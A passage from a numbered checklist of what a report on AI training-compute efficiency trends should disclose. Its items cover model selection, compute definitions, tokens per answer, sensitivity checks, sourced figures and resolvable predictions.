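3. **The models and dates.** Readers need to know which models the researcher left out, and whether the trend follows the best models, the cheapest ones or all of them.
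4. **What counts as compute.** The estimate should say whether it includes post-training, teacher models and synthetic data. It should also give the unit, because training time and cost fall with better hardware even if the recipe stays the same.
5. **Tokens per answer for both models.** Otherwise, a reader cannot tell how much of a training saving comes from more compute at inference.
6. **How sensitive the result is.** A useful report gives the rate with each influential model removed, with another plausible slope, and with both the mean and the median if it combines several trends.
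7. **The scores and compute figures themselves.** Each compute figure should come with its source and likely error, so that others can correct it and repeat the calculation.
8. **A prediction that someone else can resolve.** It should name a score on a fixed version of a test, a date and a range of training compute, and say who will run the test if the publisher retires it.
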